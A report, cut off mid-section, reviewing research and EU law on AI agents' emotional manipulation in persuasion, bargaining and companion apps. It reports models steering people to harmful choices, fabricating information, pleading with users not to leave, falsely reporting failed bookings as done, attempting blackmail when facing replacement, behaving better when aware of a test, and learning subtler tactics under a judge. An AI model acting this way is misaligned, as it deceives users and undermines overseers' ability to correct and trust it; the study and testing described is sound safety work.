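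Talking to the model changed more minds about policy than the cards did, but the instruction to manipulate made no reliable difference. The gap between the two chat groups was 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the extra cues may have made the model slightly more persuasive, had no effect or made it less persuasive. The small differences in donations could be due to chance.

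Elsewhere, instructing the model to manipulate people did make a difference. In finance, among people who already leaned towards the fund the model was promoting, 49% moved much further towards it when the model had this instruction and 42% when it had only a goal. The difference was larger in health, where 14 more people in every hundred changed their minds when the model was told to manipulate them.

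Nobody counted the cues in the health conversations, so it is hard to say whether emotion caused the result. The version with only a goal did no better than the cards, and people rated it below the midpoint for knowledge and helpfulness. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. People found the manipulative version better informed and more helpful. Its instructions may have made it livelier in conversation, and guilt and fear may have played little part.

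### When the model used fear and guilt

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people were more likely to change their minds in policy conversations that contained a particular cue. Appeals to fear and guilt went with *less* change in beliefs and behaviour. Maligning other groups and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the person went with more change in beliefs. (These are the corrected results. The researchers found an error in how they had filtered the data for an earlier version.)

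This could mean that appeals to guilt don't work, or that the model used guilt or fear when the person was already resisting, since its replies depended on the conversation so far. A salesman who pleads with customers he is about to lose will lose a larger share of the sales where he pleads, even if pleading saves a few. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign which conversations included an appeal to guilt.

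The cue counts are also uncertain. The model that counted the cues matched expert labels about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a set of harder cases it matched ordinary people's judgement only 57% of the time. The researchers also didn't adjust for having tested many combinations of cues and outcomes, so some of the links may be due to chance.

People don't seem to have minded the manipulative version much. On policy, they rated the model's helpfulness at 4.2 out of 5 under both sets of instructions, but they found the manipulative version slightly less balanced, at 3.5 compared with 3.7.

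### Is a hidden goal enough?

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, reached a similar result with 233 people and GPT-4o. Each participant faced three imaginary situations, either purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful fitness tracker options included a product that probably didn't exist and one whose subscription would eventually put it over the buyer's budget.

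Participants rated the options, talked to an agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. A neutral agent tried to help. A second agent had a hidden goal. Its prompt offered 100 points for steering the person to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and nothing for the good one. A third agent had the same goal and a list of tactics from research on manipulation.

People switched to a harmful purchase in 28% of cases with the neutral agent, 61% with the agent that had the hidden goal, and 60% with the agent that also had the list of tactics. (The paper's summary puts the neutral figure at 36%, but its detailed results give 28%, which fits the effect size reported there.) In the emotional situations, the figures were 13% with the neutral agent and about 42% with each manipulative agent.

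Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is sufficient to influence people, but their second agent also had the participant's personality scores and instructions to consider the person's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy before each reply. The experiment also had only about 39 people for each agent in each kind of situation, too few to detect a modest benefit from the list of tactics.

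The agent with the list mostly chose to be pleasant. It used "pleasure induction" in 46% of its replies about emotional difficulties and 30% of those about purchases, and guilt trips in 5% and 2%. Nobody had trained it to favor either tactic, so these rates show what a model tends to try before any training on results.

The tactics may also have made the agent's motives easier to notice. In the purchase situations, 29% of the people who talked to the agent with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the agent with only a goal and none for the neutral agent. The researchers didn't ask about motives, so more people may have been suspicious. Even so, 79% of the people who talked to the agent with the list about purchases called it helpful.

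### Spotting a tactic and predicting its effect

If people were persuaded mainly by particular tactics, a program that detected those tactics should be able to identify the conversations that changed people's minds. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested this with 1,035 people in the US and the UK. The participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some conversations, the model had a hidden incentive, which could be harmful (making the person dependent on the chatbot, for instance) or well-meaning. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

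The researchers then applied four existing methods for judging manipulation and persuasion to the transcripts. The results of the yes-or-no tests for manipulative tactics were almost uncorrelated with how far people's beliefs had moved (correlations between −0.02 and 0.04). Only a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was was reliably related to belief change, with a correlation of just 0.14.

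This measure of belief change ignores direction. A guilt trip that pushed someone 20 points away from the model's goal counted the same as one that pulled them 20 points towards it, so the result doesn't show whether any tactic won people over. Errors in spotting the tactics would also have weakened the correlations. Shen and colleagues also gave four language models the conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The predicted changes had correlations of about 0.4 with the real ones. The conversations therefore contained information that helped to predict who would change their mind but wasn't captured by the lists of tactics.

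### Facts as a competing tactic

Language models may persuade people through the information they give. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Hackenburg and colleagues found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on how many facts its replies contained. Using a larger model or tailoring the message to the person mattered less. Lin and colleagues also reported in 2025 that AI agents persuaded voters in experiments in the US, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

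This would explain why extra appeals to guilt and fear made so little difference on public policy. A model that can answer any objection with more facts is already persuasive, and a sentence telling the person to feel ashamed uses space that could have gone to another fact.

These findings don't show that emotional appeals are ineffective. The DeepMind experiments and Sabour and colleagues' study compared sets of instructions, and their agents could mix feelings and facts in any reply. A direct comparison would have one model use only emotional appeals with one group of people and another model use only evidence with a second group, with the same goal and conversation length for both.

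The balance may also be different in haggling. There is a lot to say about facial recognition, but the buyer of a used laptop may run out of relevant facts after linking to a couple of similar listings. After that, an agent trying to get another $20 off has to invent something, wait or appeal to the seller's feelings. Replies dense with information can also be dishonest. Sabour and colleagues' agent with the list of tactics used fabricated information in about 4% of its replies about purchases.

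### Chatbots that don't want to say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or character to talk to. They make money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, so most gain if people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looked at what happens when a user tries to leave.

They audited six popular apps by collecting 200 replies to goodbye messages from each. GPT-4o wrote the user's messages for four exchanges, and then the researchers' program sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies pleaded that leaving would hurt the chatbot, demanded an answer to a question, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically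 holding the user back, or carried on as if the user hadn't said goodbye.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Figures for the total vary. The average is 37.4% for the five apps that used such tactics and 31% for all six. The paper's summary gives 43%, which doesn't match the paper's own counts. The announcement of a later webinar, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), gives "over one-third", which is consistent with the five-app average.

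The audit observed only the apps' replies, so it does not establish whether the apps had learned to cling to their users because clinging was rewarded. De Freitas and colleagues do not identify the cause, and there are several possibilities. A company could have trained its model on time spent in the app, or written neediness into the instructions. On Character.ai, users create the characters, and some of them may have wanted a possessive boyfriend. A model could also be copying the way lovers part in romantic fiction.

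Comparing the apps doesn't isolate the effect of the business model either, because the six apps also differ in their models, characters and customers. Flourish, a well-being app that used no such tactics, is run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a social purpose written into its charter. This fits the idea that a company's aims matter, and it shows that a companion app can do without them. Yet Chai, which carries advertising, had the lowest rate among the other five.

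### What kept people talking

To test whether these replies work on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie. The program then told participants to say goodbye, and Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five lines modelled on the audit. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of the same five lines or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

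| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Messages people sent afterwards | Seconds they stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

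The paper's headline claim of "up to 14×" more engagement comes from the second column, where the rise from 0.23 messages to 3.60 is more than 14 times the starting figure. The effect sounds less dramatic when stated as three or four extra messages, or as 82 extra seconds.

That record belongs to the least emotional of the five lines. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" makes people wonder what the thing is, without showing hurt, fear or affection. The plea, in which Jessie said that it existed solely for the user and needed them, is the closest of the five to the emotional displays that interest a negotiator. It held people for an extra 26 seconds, the least of the five.

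Even these numbers may overstate how well the tactics work. The polite farewell ends the conversation, while most of the other lines invite a reply. Some of the difference would probably remain if Jessie had asked an ordinary question instead, such as what the person was doing that evening, but the experiment didn't test this. The participants also said goodbye only because the program told them to, so the extra time doesn't show that the lines can keep someone who really wants to leave.

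De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations that had continued after the person said goodbye, and found that three-quarters of the people had repeated that they were leaving. Many were being polite. Others were irritated or amused, and one told the pleading version "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Everyone who continued after the "one more thing" line was curious.

The questionnaire results were similar. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the "one more thing" line. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five lines, but not why they stayed longer. This suggests that they sent a quick burst of messages telling the chatbot off. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects. Harvard VPAL adds that curiosity was less likely to make people stay if they sensed an intention to manipulate them.

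These results help show what training on engagement might select. An agent rewarded for minutes of use would do better with any of the five lines than with a polite farewell, so it could learn to plead if pleading was the only alternative it had tried. If it had tried all five, it would settle on the "one more thing" hook. A company that also rewarded its agent for keeping customers would have a reason to drop the plea and the grabbed arm, because people who read those lines were much more inclined to quit. It would have no such reason to drop the hook, because readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral ending but were no more inclined to quit after it.

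### How large the effects are, how long they last and whom they reach

The effects tend to be smaller when people have to stake money on their opinions. In the DeepMind finance experiments, 27 more people in every hundred changed sides with the model given only a goal than with the cards, but only 8 more staked a bonus of about a dollar. On policy, the figures were 14 and 3. The two measures cover somewhat different groups of people, so the comparison is rough. Someone selling a $500 laptop has more at stake than any of these participants and may be harder to persuade. On the other hand, the studies used GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, and newer models have surpassed all three.

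These experiments don't show how long the effects last, because they measured beliefs straight after the conversation, and the farewell experiments allowed ten extra minutes at most. Shen and colleagues cite research by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, but there is no reason to assume that guilt lasts as well. How long an effect has to last depends on the agent's goal. A seller who gives up $40 out of sympathy has lost the money even if the sympathy is gone by the evening, whereas a companion app has to get the user to return every day.

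The evidence on who is most susceptible is thin. In Sabour and colleagues' purchase situations, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful option. Unemployed people and those who trusted AI more also tended to switch more often, but those links could be due to chance. The researchers excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, to protect them, so the study leaves out many of the people one would worry about most.

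In the DeepMind experiments, participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, the Indian participants were more willing to commit money, even though fewer of them became more convinced of a view they already held. A company that tested its agent only on Americans could be wrong about how the agent affects people elsewhere.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns people who are attached to a chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues found that the "one more thing" line worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so appeals to curiosity need hardly any relationship. Appeals to guilt probably do need one, because people tend to feel guilty towards those they are close to, and they are unlikely to become close to Jessie in 15 minutes. Some Replika users reported something like grief when the company removed the chatbot's erotic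 roleplay. The guilt appeal, which was weakest with strangers, might be much stronger with users this attached.

Heavy users also give an app more opportunities. In records from three chatbots, people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations overall, but in more than half of the longest ones. De Freitas and colleagues say that teenagers make up a large share of companion app users and may be more vulnerable to emotional influence, but their experiments included only adults.

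## Testing for and training against manipulative displays

A developer who wants an agent to bargain or sell without manipulating people first has to find out how the agent behaves now. The cheapest way is to have another language model, known as a judge, read the agent's messages and mark each manipulative cue. The judge works from a list of definitions and can review far more conversations than a human can.

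### Counting cues with a judge

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested chatbots for *dark patterns*, design tricks that steer people against their own intentions, usually for profit. Its 660 prompts were meant to provoke six such patterns, two of which are close to emotional display. "User retention" means befriending the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. "Anthropomorphization" means suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings.

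Fourteen models answered every prompt once. The judges found user retention in 77% of the replies to prompts that tested for it, and anthropomorphization in 35% of the replies to prompts that tested for that. The anthropomorphization rate ranged from 1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for Mixtral 8x7B, so developers probably have some control over it.

The prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The models are also now old. The three judges were among the models tested, and when checking for bias towards a company's own brand, the Gemini judge was more lenient with Gemini models than the other judges were.

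*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used conversations of four exchanges instead of single replies. Thirteen models advised a simulated user in 1,000 situations, such as a purchase or a life choice. GPT-4o played the user and also judged each conversation, scoring the model's use of each of 15 tactics from 0 to 10 and the user's resistance from 0 to 1. A negative correlation in this table means that the user resisted less where models used the tactic more.

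| Tactic | Average score | Correlation with the user's resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery and excessive empathy | Above 3 | −0.33 |
| Hiding a goal behind apparent neutrality | Above 3 | +0.34 |
| Making the user dependent | 2 to 3 | −0.73 |
| False urgency | Below 1 | −0.59 |
| Emotional blackmail | Below 1 | −0.81 |

Emotional blackmail was rare but had the strongest link to giving in. This doesn't establish that developers should worry about it most, because the same model rated both the blackmail and the resistance, and the link may come from how it rated them. The simulated user also had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the adviser hit a weak spot. In Akbulut and colleagues' study of real people, by contrast, appeals to guilt and fear went with less change of mind.

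The scores are also debatable. Yue and colleagues gave the advisers a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told the judge that even one extra sentence of empathy could count as manipulation. After they adjusted for how harshly each human annotator scored, the judge's totals correlated with the human totals at 0.46. Still, emotional blackmail and encouragement of dependence appeared mostly in the later exchanges, so a test that stops after one reply would miss much of both.

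Even an accurate count of manipulative cues can be a poor measure of harm when some tactics do more damage than others. Suppose that, of every 100 sellers, an agent flatters 50, costing them $1 each, and makes a fake threat to five others, costing them $40 each. A developer who removed all the flattery would cut the count by 91% but the harm by only 20%, because the threats cause 80% of the losses.

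### What the display costs the counterpart

A better test holds the offers fixed, varies only the emotional display and measures what the counterpart loses. The Amsterdam researchers did something similar with their scripted buyer. In a test of an AI agent, a simple program could make offers to every seller by the same rule, while a language model writes the messages. Half the sellers, chosen at random, would get emotional messages, and the rest would get neutral ones containing the same facts.

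The comparison has to include failed deals, which count as zero gain. Suppose that 100 sellers get neutral messages and 80 of them sell the laptop, at an average of $450. That is $50 above their limit of $400, so the average gain across all 100 is $40. If 100 other sellers get messages expressing hurt and 76 of them sell, at an average of $440, the average gain is $30.40, so the display costs sellers an average of $9.60.

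This kind of test is affordable. If sellers' gains typically vary by about $30, a developer would need roughly 140 people in each group to reliably detect a $10 loss. But the sellers have to be people, and researchers can't ethically cause them serious harm, which limits what the test can measure. Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes for this reason.

A loss doesn't prove manipulation, either, since a truthful warning that the agent will leave can also lower the price.

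### Whether the agent follows through

The developer therefore also needs to check whether the agent backs up its displays with action, by collecting cases in which a seller refused a demand and comparing how often the agent then left.

Suppose the agent walks away after 6% of refused angry demands and 5% of refused neutral ones. A seller who would gain $80 from the sale loses an average of $4.80 by refusing the angry agent and $4 by refusing the neutral one. The anger adds only 80 cents to the expected loss, so the seller should ignore it. Giving up $20 to keep the sale would make sense only if the chance of the agent leaving were above 25%. With 1,000 refusals of each kind, the margin of error on the one-point difference would be about two points, which is small enough to rule out any useful signal.

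Simulated sellers are good enough for much of this test, because it concerns what the agent does, not how people react. They can also refuse every demand, which tests whether the agent follows through on each threat. The developer should compare cases where the current price is the same. Otherwise, an agent that gets angry mostly at high prices may leave more often after anger just because the price is high, which the seller already knows.

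The test works for displays that imply an action. Anger implies that the agent will leave, and "it's all I can afford" implies that it won't pay more. Guilt trips and a companion chatbot's declarations of love don't imply anything so definite.

An agent may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic had to run its blackmail experiments with an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version was so aware of being tested that it never attempted blackmail in that scenario.

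### Changing the reward

Once a developer can detect unbacked displays, it can penalise them in training. In the earlier example of an agent that threatens to leave unless the price drops to $420, half the sellers refused. The agent gained $40 on average if it was bluffing and $30 if it carried out its threats. If training subtracts a penalty *F* each time the agent threatens to leave and then stays, bluffing earns 40 − *F*/2 dollars on average, so carrying out the threat becomes the better policy once *F* is above $20.

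The agent is then honest but no gentler. It walks out on half of its sellers, so both sides lose sales that would have suited them. It could have avoided the penalty by making no threats, but then it would have paid $460 every time and gained only $20. So penalizing an agent for displays it doesn't back up may lead it to back them up instead of dropping them.

The penalty also misses every bluff that succeeds. In simulation, a developer could fix this by rewinding the conversation to the threat, making the seller refuse, and watching what the agent does. None of the negotiation experiments described so far included this test.

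Rewards could also depend on what the counterpart thinks later. Williams and colleagues point out that immediate approval is a poor guide because harm can take time to appear and users often can't see what an agent has done. For example, a seller might rate the deal a week later, after learning that the angry buyer would have stayed and paid $460.

But later judgement can reward manipulation too. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a model advised users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. Simulated users who went ahead had a good time and tended to rate the model's later replies higher, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers call this simulation unrealistic, but some real customers may also be pleased with a bad decision for a while.

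Returns are harder to dispute, and shops already record them, so using them needs no judge. Suppose a shop's agent starts pressuring customers, and its sales rise from 50 to 56 per 100 customers while its returns rise from 4 to 12. Once returns are counted a month later, the shop has kept 44 sales instead of 46, so the pressure looks worse even though it raised initial sales. Tracking returns protects only people who notice the problem and can undo the sale, though, and someone who has sold a laptop too cheaply usually can't.

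Developers could also penalise deals that leave the counterpart worse off than no deal. Bergemann and colleagues recommend an explicit penalty when an agent accepts a loss for its own side. In simulated practice, developers could apply the same penalty when the agent talks a seller into selling below cost. The penalty wouldn't stop the agent from taking most of the gain in an ordinary sale.

### Safety data and vetoes

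Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the manipulation that their models learned from simulated users' approval. They first mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. But the models scored better on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have thought the problem was solved.

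The tests were poor at detecting the effects of the harmful training. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and when only 2% of simulated users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read the practice conversations and veto the harmful ones, so that the model being trained wouldn't learn from them. To identify harmful conversations, they tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a harm score from 1 to 5. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case.

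In one task, the model was supposed to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Without vetoes, it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. Vetoes stopped this lie, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy-like conversations, the vetoes removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned to be harmful from the borderline cases that got through.

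Training an agent against a judge can teach it subtler tactics. For example, suppose a judge flags some of a buying agent's messages, and each flag cuts its reward by $20.

| Buyer's message | Average saving | Chance of a flag | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Could you do $420?" | $24 | 0% | $24 |
| "You're breaking my heart. $420?" | $36 | 90% | $18 |
| "I'd so hoped this would work out. $420?" | $33 | 10% | $31 |

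The penalty shifts training from favouring the broken-heart message to favouring the wistful one, and the share of flagged messages falls from 90% to 10%. That fall overstates how well the safeguard worked, because the wistful message still brings in $9 more than the neutral one, compared with $12 more for the broken-heart message. The penalty would have to exceed $90 before training favoured the neutral message.

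A developer can test for manipulative displays with a second judge, or preferably a panel of people, not used in training. Letting the judge read the agent's private reasoning may not help much. Williams and colleagues found that their models' reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### Changing how the sale works

Some safeguards change the conditions under which an agent bargains, rather than the agent itself. In Bergemann and colleagues' bargaining system, an agent uses separate commands to make offers, answer them and send messages, and only the offers and answers are binding. The researchers wanted to avoid arguments over whether a price mentioned in conversation was an offer, but a marketplace could use the same separation to protect people. A seller could hide the messages and look only at the offers. The marketplace could also add a "final offer"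 command that stops the agent from bidding higher afterwards, so that the seller could trust a claim that an offer was final, whatever the agent's tone.

An operator can also instruct the agent to write neutrally. Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to put objectivity and the user's autonomy first and to avoid emotional intervention. Its average score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03 points and its score for encouraging dependence by 1.41. Telling it to push the user towards a particular outcome raised the two scores by 0.36 and 0.70. The same instructions to GPT-5.4 made almost no difference to the user's resistance. (The users were simulated throughout, and some milder tactics became more common in DeepSeek-V3.2 under the protective instructions.)

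An agent can be dishonest in a neutral tone. The trained agent buying men's cologne wrote "I can go no higher" without any emotion, and the statement was false.

Telling people that they are dealing with a program may not make them much less likely to give in to its anger. The Californian sellers knew, and still conceded far more to an angry program than to a happy one. Publishing the agent's record might help more. A seller who reads "this buyer left after 6% of refused angry demands" doesn't need to guess how likely the buyer is to leave.

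A cooling-off period would let either side cancel within, say, a day. This would give guilt and fear time to fade, but a false belief can last much longer. A seller who thought the buyer was about to leave will probably still think so the next morning. Honest buyers would also have to wait a day to be sure the laptop was theirs.

Finally, the seller could have its own agent read the buyer's messages and pass on the substance without the tone, such as "offers $420 and says it will leave if you refuse". The agent could then check that claim against the buyer's record. If the buyer's anger did reflect a real willingness to leave, the seller would lose a useful signal unless the record replaced it. The filter is also a language model, so the buyer can try to fool it with prompt injection, as one of the most successful agents in the MIT competition did. The case for published records, cooling-off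 periods and filters is mostly inference, since the bargaining experiments haven't tested them.

### The cost of a colder agent

People often value warmth, so removing it has a downside. Kran and colleagues treat anthropomorphization as a dark pattern, but they also cite research in which humanlike chatbots helped people open up, eased loneliness and reduced suicidal thoughts.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that it is hard to reduce a model's warmth without side effects. Strengthening the patterns for "happy", "loving" or "calm" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model more sycophantic, while weakening them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user feared that their paintings predicted disasters. The unmodified model politely disagreed and suggested that the user might talk to someone about their anxiety. With "loving" strengthened, it called the paintings a gift. With "loving"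 weakened, it disagreed more bluntly and without the kindness. With "calm" weakened, it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately.

Anthropic's stated aim is for its AI to disagree honestly and warmly, as a trusted adviser would. A narrower rule might be enough for a bargaining agent. The agent could be friendly as long as it didn't show anger, hurt or desperation that misrepresented what it would do next.

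### Comparing the inside with the outside

The same research may make it possible to check a display against the model's internal activity. For each of the 171 emotions, the researchers had the model write about 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion, without naming it. They averaged the model's internal activity on these stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a pattern for each emotion, which they can look for in any conversation or add to the model's activity to see what changes.

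The patterns respond to more than emotional words. In one check, a cheerful user said a painkiller had worked wonders and asked for help getting more. The pattern for "terrified" became stronger when the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount.

The patterns also affect serious decisions. In the blackmail test, the model played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. It attempted blackmail 22% of the time. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and fell to zero when they strengthened the "calm" one. Moderate anger also increased blackmail, but with extreme anger the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage.

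To compare inner state with display, the researchers generated dialogues in which a character felt one emotion and showed another. In one, a man who is desperate after missing a promotion chats calmly with a colleague. The researchers found patterns for "emotion deflection", which become active when a situation implies an emotion that the speaker isn't showing. While the model was writing its blackmail email in polite business language, the pattern for deflected anger was active and the ordinary pattern for anger was only weakly active.

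The deflection patterns are not a reliable test for hidden emotions. Strengthening them had little effect on blackmail, so they seem to represent the act of not showing anger rather than a hidden anger that drives behaviour. The researchers also trained a program to identify a character's underlying emotion from the model's activity. When the character was hiding the emotion, the program chose correctly among 15 emotions 76% of the time, compared with 7% by chance. But on ordinary text it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues it was trained on.

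Anthropic found no lasting emotional state that belonged to the assistant. The patterns mostly follow the emotion relevant to the next few words, and the model uses the same ones for the user and for fictional characters. An agent writing a furious message would therefore probably show the anger pattern whether or not it was going to leave. For the laptop seller, a measure of whether the agent plans to leave would be more useful than a measure of its anger. These findings don't settle whether the model feels anything. Only someone with access to the model's internal activity can make these measurements.

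Anthropic suggests monitoring the patterns during real use, so that strong desperation or anger would trigger extra checks. It also warns against simply punishing displays of negative emotion in training, because the model might learn to hide the emotion and keep the behaviour that goes with it. An agent trained never to sound angry or desperate could still bluff just as often while sounding pleasant.

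## Laws and company rules on emotional manipulation by AI

No law in the European Union, the United States or China specifically forbids an AI agent from feigning anger while haggling. Whether doing so is illegal depends on who runs the agent, who it is haggling with and how much that person could lose.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI, including some kinds of manipulation, since February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all hold for the ban on manipulation to apply. The table applies them to an agent that tells the laptop seller it is about to leave when it would in fact stay and pay more.

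| Condition | The laptop agent |
|---|---|
| Somebody markets, supplies or uses an AI system | Met by the company that supplies the agent (the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes) |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met, because the threat is false |
| The techniques materially distort a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | Arguable, since the seller gives up $40 because of a false belief but knows that buyers bluff |
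| The distortion causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Almost certainly not met |

The European Commission accepts that AI systems may learn to deceive "simply because this increases their performance", for instance through reinforcement learning, and that the ban applies whatever the provider intended. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, later amendments widened the original proposal to cover systems that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour. A system may still fall outside the ban if the manipulation is incidental and its provider took suitable precautions, which gives developers a legal reason to test their agents before release.

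The Commission says lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions as long as it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and lets people judge for themselves. Its example of manipulation is a system that secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

A second ban protects people whose age, disability or social or economic situation makes them vulnerable. Under the guidelines, this may include people who are temporarily unemployed or deep in debt, so a debt collection agent that learned to frighten them would be more likely to fall under this ban than the laptop agent. Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it may fall under the general ban on manipulation. Both bans require significant harm, so a companion app that makes people dependent and suicidal could be illegal, while one that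 uses a humanlike manner just to be more engaging would not be.

National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone can complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly. But its guidelines aren't binding. *Prohibited practices*, a summary by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

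The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 without changing its rules on manipulation. The amendment adds bans on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (Council of the European Union, 2026). The bans took effect on 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that a separate duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, has applied since 2 August. This would stop the laptop agent from posing as a person, but not from displaying anger.

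### Twenty dollars, a million times

Suppose a retailer's AI agent sells laptops to the public. It tells each customer, in a hurt tone, that it is about to sell the laptop to someone else. This is false, and it makes customers pay an average of $20 more. Over a million sales, customers lose $20 million.

An authority could try to use that total under the AI Act, because the European Commission lists the number of people affected as one sign of significant harm. But the Commission also says that the effects on individuals should be "always material and significant in each case". Overpaying by $20 hardly meets that standard, even if a million customers do it, because the effect on each customer is the same. Akbulut and colleagues counted effects below the legal threshold partly because small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society.

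Consumer law has no such threshold. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits businesses from misleading or pressuring consumers into decisions they would not otherwise have made. An authority doesn't have to prove that anyone actually changed their mind, only that the practice is likely to affect the decision of an average consumer, meaning someone reasonably well informed and observant. Agreeing to pay an extra $20 is a purchasing decision, and a false claim about a rival buyer could easily affect it.

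The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. It includes falsely saying that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush the consumer. Another item is telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is in danger if they don't buy. (An agent can't lose its livelihood, but it could write that it will be switched off if it misses its sales target. Whether that would count is unclear.)

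A hurt tone without a false claim is harder to challenge. The authority would have to show that the agent exerted undue influence, or that the display fell short of professional standards and was likely to distort the consumer's decision. A company could reply that its agent only expressed disappointment, as salespeople do.

The original laptop sale may also fall outside consumer law. The directive covers businesses that promote, sell or supply products to consumers, so it doesn't apply when two private individuals haggle, even if one uses an agent. It's less clear whether it covers a company that uses agents to buy laptops cheaply from the public, because the consumer is then the seller.

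These rules may soon change, because the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act in November 2026. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty new obligations. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the new obligations include bans on manipulative design and rules for AI agents that act on people's behalf. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would protect people well where AI agents are involved. Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it.

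### A code for the most capable models

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers only the most capable of these models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation.

The code defines this as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". One laptop seller is neither, though a million customers could be a large population. But the code focuses on models that greatly increase somebody's ability to manipulate, especially over long conversations in which people can't reasonably detect it. The definition includes threats to democracy and fundamental rights, and an agent that overcharges everyone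 by $20 isn't an obvious example.

The code binds the developers that sign it, not the shops that use their models. Developers test their own models and report to the Commission's AI Office. They have to show that their tests predict what happens outside the laboratory, for example by documenting how the two settings differ. That should discourage developers from testing only on simulated customers, because Akbulut and colleagues point out that such tests are only as good as the simulation.

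Companies are still working out what to test. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting where signatories discussed how to define realistic scenarios.

### American law

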